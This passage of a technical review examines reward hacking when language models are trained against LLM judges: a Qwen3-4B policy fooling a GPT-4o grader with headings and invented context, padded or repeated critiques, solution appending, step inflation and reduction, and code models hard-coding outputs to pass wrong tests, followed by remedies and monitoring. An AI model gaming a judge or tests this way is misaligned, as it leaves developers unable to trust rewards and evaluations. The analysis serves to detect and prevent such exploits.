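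To test whether the layout mattered, Su had GPT-4o and then GPT-5 add structure to existing responses without changing their answers. GPT-4o graded the new versions. The table shows the percentage it approved.

| Responses | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Affected run, SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
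| Untrained Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Affected run, HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

Reformatting helped the untrained model on both sets of questions. Su argues that it didn't help the affected policy because that policy's style already suited the judge. Three of the four comparisons fit this explanation, but GPT-4o's reformatting raised the affected policy's SimpleQA score by 10 points.

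The test may also overstate the effect of layout. GPT-4o and GPT-5 can answer many of the questions and could have corrected some responses while reformatting them. This would explain why GPT-5, the stronger model, produced larger gains for the untrained model. Counting how many reformatted responses contained the known answer would help show whether they did.

Layout probably explains only part of the gain. On SimpleQA, reformatting added 12 to 15 points to the untrained model's score, but the affected run scored 26 points higher. The invented context may account for some of the rest, perhaps by giving the judge more statements that seemed relevant to the known answer. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), which used the SimpleQA grading prompt for training, warns that weaker judges may accept very long wrong answers.

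The style worked on SimpleQA, which the policy had never trained on. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found a similar pattern in 814 training runs on factual questions. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question only. But when a judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, the model learned to refuse 98% of new questions of that kind. A preference for headings isn't tied to any question, so it should carry over to new questions at least as easily. Testing on new questions is therefore a poor safeguard when the same judge supplies the reward and grades the test.

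### Why only one run was affected

Su didn't test why the other 15 runs didn't develop the exploit. Four of them trained only on mathematics with an automatic answer check, so they never used GPT-4o's approval as a reward. Eight mixed HotpotQA with mathematics and questions that the model should decline to answer. HotpotQA made up only 40% or 45% of the data in those runs, so the policy had fewer chances to find the exploit, and the other tasks may have discouraged the style.

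The three other models that trained only on HotpotQA may not have learned the exploit because they rarely wrote the right headings together with invented context. That would fit Lyu and colleagues' finding that policies first exploit patterns they already produce often enough. The difference could also be due to chance, since Su appears to have run each setup once. Repeating the four HotpotQA runs with different random seeds would show whether Qwen3-4B is unusually prone to the exploit.

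Su later replaced the long grading prompt, which had worked examples and many special rules, with a five-line prompt for checking whether two answers mean the same thing. Su has not seen the exploit since, but doesn't say how many runs this covers. If the exploit occurred in one out of 16 runs with the old prompt, there would be about a one-in-five chance of not seeing it in 24 more runs with that same prompt.

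Among the mathematical cases, this most resembles solution appending, since the policy surrounds a failed answer with text that makes the judge approve it. The mechanisms are probably different, because the judge of the Aya response may have graded the added exercise instead of the real problem, while Su's judge had the right question and its answer, and the added text contained no second problem to grade. The reward formula was not at fault, since a judge that compared the answers correctly would have given the extra text no credit.

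### Too many critiques, then repeated ones

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the policy is trained as a judge. It reads two responses, critiques them and chooses the better one. With only two options, a policy rewarded solely for its choice can earn the reward by guessing. Among existing models, 20% to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques. The researchers therefore added a bonus for critiques that matched those written by people.

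They first measured the match by recall, the share of human points covered, which led to the excess critiques mentioned earlier. They then switched to F1, which also considers the share of the model's critiques that match a human point. The final version gives the bonus only when F1 exceeds 0.5 and the model has chosen the right response.

| Critiques written | Human points matched | Recall | F1 |
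|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Ten critiques earn the full score under recall but no bonus under F1. The threshold still allows some padding, since a model that matches both points can add three unnecessary critiques and keep the bonus.

The researchers labelled 49 sets of critiques by hand and compared several automatic measures with their labels. Recall over all the human points, calculated by Gemini 2.5 Pro, was the most accurate, agreeing on 46 of the 49 sets. An F1 score based only on the main points agreed on 45. Because this comparison used existing critiques, it did not show what would happen once a model was trained to raise recall.

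This is the closest of the three cases to step inflation. Even if the comparison with the human critiques were perfect, a model that covered every point would get full recall, however many irrelevant points it added. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports what may be the same incentive in ordinary answers, which a judge scored against a checklist. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the items that required something to be present, but length was almost unrelated to whether answers met the items that required something to be absent. The paper doesn't establish that the checklist caused the growth.

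Even with F1, the model repeated identical critiques late in longer training runs, and its responses became excessively long. The bonus rose while the reward for choosing the better response fell. The researchers give no figures for either exploit, so it is unclear how much worse the model's choices became.

Repetition shouldn't raise a correctly calculated F1, so this exploit, unlike the padding under recall, depends on a scoring error. Suppose people made three points and the model matches one of them with a single critique, for an F1 of 0.5. Writing that critique three times should leave F1 unchanged if the scorer counts distinct points, or lower it to 0.33 if each copy counts as a separate critique. F1 would rise to 1 only if the scorer mistook the copies for matches to all three points. The error may instead have come from a second model, which predicted the bonus for training examples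 that had no human critiques and might have overvalued repetition.

The researchers then told the scorer to check for repeated points first and give a score of zero if it found any. The finished judge used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, against 1,633 for a judge trained only on its choices, so its critiques were probably not repetitive. When the researchers used each judge to train another model, the judge trained with human critiques also led to shorter responses. They didn't report a similar test for the judge that had learned to write too many critiques, so nobody knows whether its padding would have spread to the models it graded.

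## What format checks, step penalties and other remedies stop

The format check that Rahman and colleagues used is the remedy with the clearest evidence behind it. A program multiplies the judge's verdict by the result of the check:

r = f × y

Here y is the verdict, and f is 1 only if the response has one pair of answer tags, one boxed expression and no text after the answer. The judge approved the Aya response, so its reward was 1 without the format check. The response fails the check, so f is 0 and the reward becomes 0 whatever the verdict.

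### Three rules applied together

The Aya response appears to follow the first rule, because the added exercise has no answer tags. It seems to break the second by boxing more than one result, and it breaks the third because both copies of the exercise come after the answer. A check that only counted answer tags would therefore have accepted it.

Either of the other two rules would have caught this response, but each is easy to evade on its own. The policy could get past a check that only counted boxes by leaving the exercise's result unboxed, and past a ban on text after the answer by solving the exercise before answering. Rahman and colleagues didn't test the rules separately, so it is unclear whether one would have been enough in practice.

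A response can also follow all three rules and still contain an unrelated exercise. The policy could fail at the real problem, or skip it, then solve the exercise inside ordinary step tags and box only that result. The runs with the check didn't collapse, so either the policy rarely wrote such responses or the judge rejected them. The first explanation is plausible because in textbooks one exercise usually ends before the next begins, so a policy that learned from them would seldom start a new exercise before answering the current one.

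The check also changes the advantage that GRPO assigns to an appended response. The table shows this advantage for one such response in a group of 16, assuming that the judge approves it and every correct solution but rejects the rest.

| Correct solutions among the other 15 | Advantage without the check | Advantage with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.87 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.48 | −0.58 |
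| 8 | +0.88 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0 | −3.87 |

On problems the policy never solves, the format check stops reinforcing appending but doesn't discourage it. The policy learns not to append from problems it sometimes solves, and this should carry over to harder problems because it can append the same exercise to any answer.

Instead of rejecting the response, a program could delete everything after the first answer before the judge reads it. The judge would then see only the attempt that ends in 2.5. Adding text after the answer would neither raise nor lower the reward, so the policy might keep doing it. The format check gives such responses zero, but it also gives zero to a correct solution followed by a stray sentence. Fine-tuning the policy on the required layout before reinforcement learning makes zeros for correct solutions less common.

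### Valid solutions with 39 steps or one

Step inflation and step reduction don't break any of the three rules. Whether a solution has 39 pairs of step tags or one, f is 1 as long as the solution ends with a single boxed answer. The 39-step solution to the base problem came from a run with the check on.

The check could set limits on the number of steps. A maximum of 20 would have ruled out the 39-step solution, but under the step-share reward, the policy would still gain by stretching 10 steps to 20. A minimum of five would rule out one-step solutions, but the policy could put nearly all its work in one step and a few words in each of the others. Any limit would also reject some good solutions, because problems differ in how much work they need. Requiring an exact number of steps, as Chang and colleagues did for how-to instructions, works only when someone knows the right number.

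Limits can therefore contain the two patterns, but the incentive remains until the reward itself changes.

### What a step penalty would have to do

Rahman and colleagues seem to have tried step penalties with both Selective Advantage and Global Step-Reward, but they don't publish the penalties' formula, size or results.

A fixed deduction for every step is unlikely to have worked for both designs. It would counter the growth in steps under Selective Advantage, but it would push solutions under Global Step-Reward further towards a single step. Global Step-Reward would need a penalty for having too few steps, or for deviating from a target number.

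Even for step inflation alone, it is hard to choose the right size. Suppose the step-share reward included a deduction of λ per step:

r = 0.4 × (1 − w/n) + 0.6 × y − λn

Here n is the number of steps and w is the number that the judge marks incorrect. Splitting a correct step adds 0.4w / (n(n + 1)) to the step share's part of the reward, but the step penalty subtracts λ. If w stays the same, splitting increases the total reward until n is about √(0.4w/λ). The table shows the number of steps that gives the highest reward.

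| Deduction per step (λ) | No wrong steps | One wrong step | Four wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 6 | 13 |

No single value of λ works for all three columns. If the deduction is small, a model can still raise its reward by adding steps to solutions with errors, and if it is large, the model gains by merging steps even in those solutions. A solution with no errors already has a step share of 1, so each extra step only lowers its reward, and the reward is always highest with one step.

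Making the deduction smaller doesn't necessarily weaken its effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all 16 solutions to a problem are correct, 15 with ten steps and one with nine. The nine-step solution gets an advantage of +3.87 whether the deduction per step, λ, is 0.01 or 0.0001. As the policy improves, more groups contain only correct solutions, so the pressure to merge steps could grow during training. Wu and colleagues saw this merging when they deducted 0.01 for each extra paragraph.

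A deduction that applies only outside a range would avoid part of this problem. With a deduction of 0.005 for each step beyond 20, adding a 21st step wouldn't raise the reward for any solution with up to five wrong steps, and shortening a correct 15-step solution wouldn't raise its reward either. A similar deduction below some minimum number of steps could discourage one-step solutions. Nobody has published a test of this with step marks, but Chang and colleagues' length reward also falls only outside a range, and it kept instructions close to the length of the originals.

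For Global Step-Reward, correcting the baseline that favours short solutions would be simpler than adding a second incentive to offset its effect. Cheng and colleagues did this for their classifier's step scores by subtracting the baseline once per token.

### Using only the verdict

If the reward leaves out the step marks, its formula no longer rewards the model for splitting or merging steps. With the format check on, this design beat the step-share reward and matched Global Step-Reward, though Selective Advantage did better on the three tests tracked during training.

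Results from repeated attempts suggest that the improvement was broad. With 16 attempts per problem, the policy solved 23.3% of AIME 2025 problems at least once before reinforcement learning and 40.0% after training on PRM-CoT's verdict. Training on the ground-truth reward brought the share to 33.3%. On MATH-500, the share rose from 88.6% to 92.2%. A policy that used one trick for every problem would probably have gained little from extra attempts.

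A verdict-only reward can still favour long solutions if the judge approves them more readily. There is good evidence on how this remedy affects accuracy, but none on how it affects step inflation or step reduction, because there are no step counts for the verdict-only run.

### Known answers for a tenth of the problems

Cheng and colleagues added a small amount of ground truth to PURE, their method for training on a classifier's step scores. The classifier scored the responses to all of the about 8,000 training problems. A random 800 of the problems had known answers, and a correct response to one of these earned an extra reward of 1. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks.

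| Starting model | Classifier only | Known answers only | Classifier and 10% known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The combination did best with all three models, but nearly all of its gain in the first row comes from AMC 2023, where accuracy was 82.5% with the combination and 60.0% with the classifier alone. On the other four tests, the two policies differ by only 0.6 points on average. The five scores printed for the classifier-only policy also average 48.3%, not the published 49.3%, so at least one of the published figures is wrong. The gains of two to three points with the other models are probably a better guide to the combination's effect.

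These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so the training curves are more relevant to reward hacking. When a tenth of the problems had known answers, training did not produce the empty answers that ended the classifier-only runs, and it was about as stable as when all the problems had them.

A rough calculation shows why a tenth might not always be enough. Suppose an exploit raises the judge's reward by g on every problem but always gives a wrong answer. If a share p of the problems have known answers and an honest attempt is right with probability s, the exploit costs p × s on average. It still pays if

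g > p × s

With p = 0.1 and s = 0.6, an exploit increases the total reward if it raises the judge's reward by more than 0.06. Solution appending would easily exceed that threshold. If a judge approved 60% of honest attempts and every appended response, g would be 0.4, and two-thirds of the problems would need known answers to cancel the gain. Giving known answers more weight would have the same effect.

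The calculation leaves out how policies find exploits. Rewards based on known answers also reinforce honest solutions, which may keep a policy from writing empty answers often enough to learn from them. This could be why PURE's mixed run stayed stable.

The balance between the two rewards also matters. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, the run collapsed even though a tenth of the problems had known answers. The model's repetitive responses were passing the answer check, so more known answers might not have helped.

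Using known answers in the reward also does not stop a policy from padding its solutions. Ye and colleagues found this when they added an average step score to a reward that used known answers throughout. Among correct solutions, training still favours those with higher step scores.

### Training judges on deliberate errors

A judge that catches more mistakes leaves fewer for the policy to exploit. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained a judge against a second model that is rewarded for fooling it. The second model rewrites a correct step from a reference solution. Its reward is 1 if the new step is wrong and the judge accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the judge catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The judge's reward is 1 for a correct mark and −1 for an incorrect one.

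Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B and take turns, with five updates each. A program decides whether a rewritten step is really wrong by comparing features such as its numbers and the order of its operations with those of the reference. Half of the judge's training examples are correct steps. The rest come from current and earlier versions of its opponent, so that the judge can still catch older mistakes.

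The opponent's errors became subtler during training. On a problem about rolling a die, it miscounted the odd faces early in training, and later took a simple average of probabilities instead of a weighted one.

Juneja and colleagues then used the judge to train Gemma-3-12B with GRPO.

| Reward | MATH-500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 76.8 | 43.2 | 35.6 |
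| Correct final answer | 80.0 | 48.2 | 40.0 |
| Best earlier process judge | 83.0 | 51.6 | 43.2 |
| Adversarially trained judge | 86.8 | 58.6 | 48.0 |

The adversarially trained judge led to the highest accuracy on all three tests. This is good evidence that it provides a better reward, but accuracy alone doesn't show how well it resists a particular exploit.

Solution appending could still work against this judge, because its opponent only rewrites steps within a genuine solution, and an appended exercise contains no wrong step. An opponent that could also attach unrelated exercises would produce examples of solution appending for the judge to train on, much as training on cut-off responses led another judge to reject near-empty answers. The judge also misses some errors in ordinary mathematics. It accepted a solution that used the alternating series test on a series whose terms don't alternate,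 and Juneja and colleagues suspect that the opponent has trouble producing errors of this kind.

Better error detection could strengthen the incentive for step inflation. Under the step-share reward, stretching a rejected solution from 10 steps to 20 earns an extra 0.02 if the judge finds one wrong step, but 0.06 if it finds three. A stricter judge would help against step reduction only by making it harder to hide errors inside a single step.

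### Misleading tests in code generation

In code generation, too, a simple rule could catch some exploits, while others need a change in training. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write a program, see one failed test and revise the program. The reward was the share of hidden tests that the program passed. To see how the models handled faulty feedback, the researchers made two visible tests wrong by swapping their expected outputs.

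The models often changed correct programs to satisfy the wrong tests. GPT-5 sorted the resulting errors into types, and its labels matched the researchers' own on 47 of 50 examples. The table shows the counts for Qwen3-8B.

| Type of error | Before training | After training | After training with wrong tests included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding an answer for one input | 73 | 435 | 15 |
| Bending the program's logic to fit the test | 67 | 171 | 6 |
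| Solving a different problem | 89 | 249 | 64 |

Hard-coding is usually a block of code that recognises a particular input and returns a fixed output. An automated check could look for such blocks, much as the format check looks for text after the answer. But even if it found every one, it would have missed about half of the errors after ordinary training, because a program that solves the wrong problem can look normal.

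Including wrong tests in the training data cut the total from 855 to 85, but the model did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of coding problems, apparently because it had become too reluctant to act on feedback. The comparison with mathematics is loose because these models were reacting to bad feedback while revising their work, and their reward did not come from a judge.

### Warning signs during training

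The most reliable sign of an exploited judge is a reward that rises while accuracy on problems with known answers falls. In the appending runs, the reward reached 1.0 as accuracy on MATH-500 approached zero. Cheng and colleagues recorded whether each answer was correct even in runs that didn't use this information for training, and reward and accuracy diverged at update 270. A few hundred problems with known answers are enough for this monitoring, even when the rest of the training data has none.

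The timing of checks matters because training can collapse very quickly. In the run with doubled step scores, the correct responses showed no problem until update 361, and training had collapsed by update 365. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 50 updates, so testing accuracy only at those checkpoints would not have revealed the collapse until update 400.

That run also shows why it helps to examine rewarded responses separately. Wrong responses were long and repetitive well before the collapse and did no harm. The problem began when correct responses also became repetitive or hit the length limit, because training then reinforced the repetition. An average over all responses would have made this change harder to see.

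A plot of the average number of steps would reveal step inflation and step reduction, which accuracy can miss because a policy can split or merge steps without changing its final answer. The plot works best alongside the number of tokens, which shows whether the policy is writing more or only moving its tags.

Step inflation may leave more time to react. In the base problem, the solution grew from 19 steps to 39 over 190 updates, or about one step every ten updates. This is only one example, but it suggests that a limit on the average step count could trigger an alarm long before solutions doubled in length.

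### Predicting when exploitation begins

Monitoring can only detect an exploit after a run has started. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to predict an exploit's onset beforehand. They define onset as the first update at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit a loophole. They collected 325 training runs with two sizes of Qwen3 on coding problems whose tests had two known loopholes.

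Instead of simulating the model itself, SimHack tracks the probabilities of a correct response, an exploit and anything else for each training problem. At each simulated update, it draws a batch of responses from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities according to patterns learned from real runs. An exploit that succeeds on one problem can therefore become more likely on others. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onset times.

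The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict exploitation in eight training set-ups with the four-billion-parameter model. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the same set-up. It also ranked the set-ups by risk fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Using it to order the training problems let the policy train 96.6% longer before exploitation took over.

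The starting rate of exploitation alone was a poor predictor of when the onset would come, because some policies that exploited the tests more often at first took longer to reach it. Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, found that exploitation began sooner when the policy produced an exploitable pattern more often and the judge accepted it more often. The difference may come from the training set-ups. Deng and colleagues varied theirs deliberately and found that the onset came sooner when they sampled more responses per problem or moved from easy problems to hard ones.

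Applying this method to a generative judge would require earlier runs in which the exploit occurred and a program that recognises it. A program can easily recognise solution appending by the text after the answer, and a one-step solution by its tags. Step inflation is harder to count because it is a matter of degree. Someone would have to decide how many steps are too many for each problem before a simulator could predict when half the solutions would reach that number.

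### Remedies compared

In the table, "tested" means that someone has published a relevant training run, sometimes with a classifier as the judge. "Inferred" means that the answer follows from the reward formula or from related experiments.

| Remedy | Solution appending | Step inflation | Step reduction | Near-empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format check with all three rules | Tested: stops it | Tested: doesn't stop it | Tested: doesn't stop it | Inferred: stops only those that break the layout |
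| Verdict as the whole reward | Tested: fails without the format check | Inferred: removes the formula's incentive | Inferred: removes the formula's incentive | Tested: fails with some judges |
| Deduction for every step | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: depends on its size | Tested with paragraphs: can cause merging | Unknown |
| Deduction only outside a range | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: limits it | Inferred: limits it | Unknown |
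| Baseline subtracted once per token | Inferred: no effect | Unknown | Tested with a classifier: stops it | Tested with a classifier: doesn't stop them |
| Known answers for 10% of problems | Inferred: probably too few | Tested: fails even with all answers known | Inferred: doesn't stop it | Tested with a classifier: stops them at the original weights |
| Judge trained on deliberate errors | Unknown | Inferred: doesn't stop it | Inferred: removes part of the incentive | Unknown |
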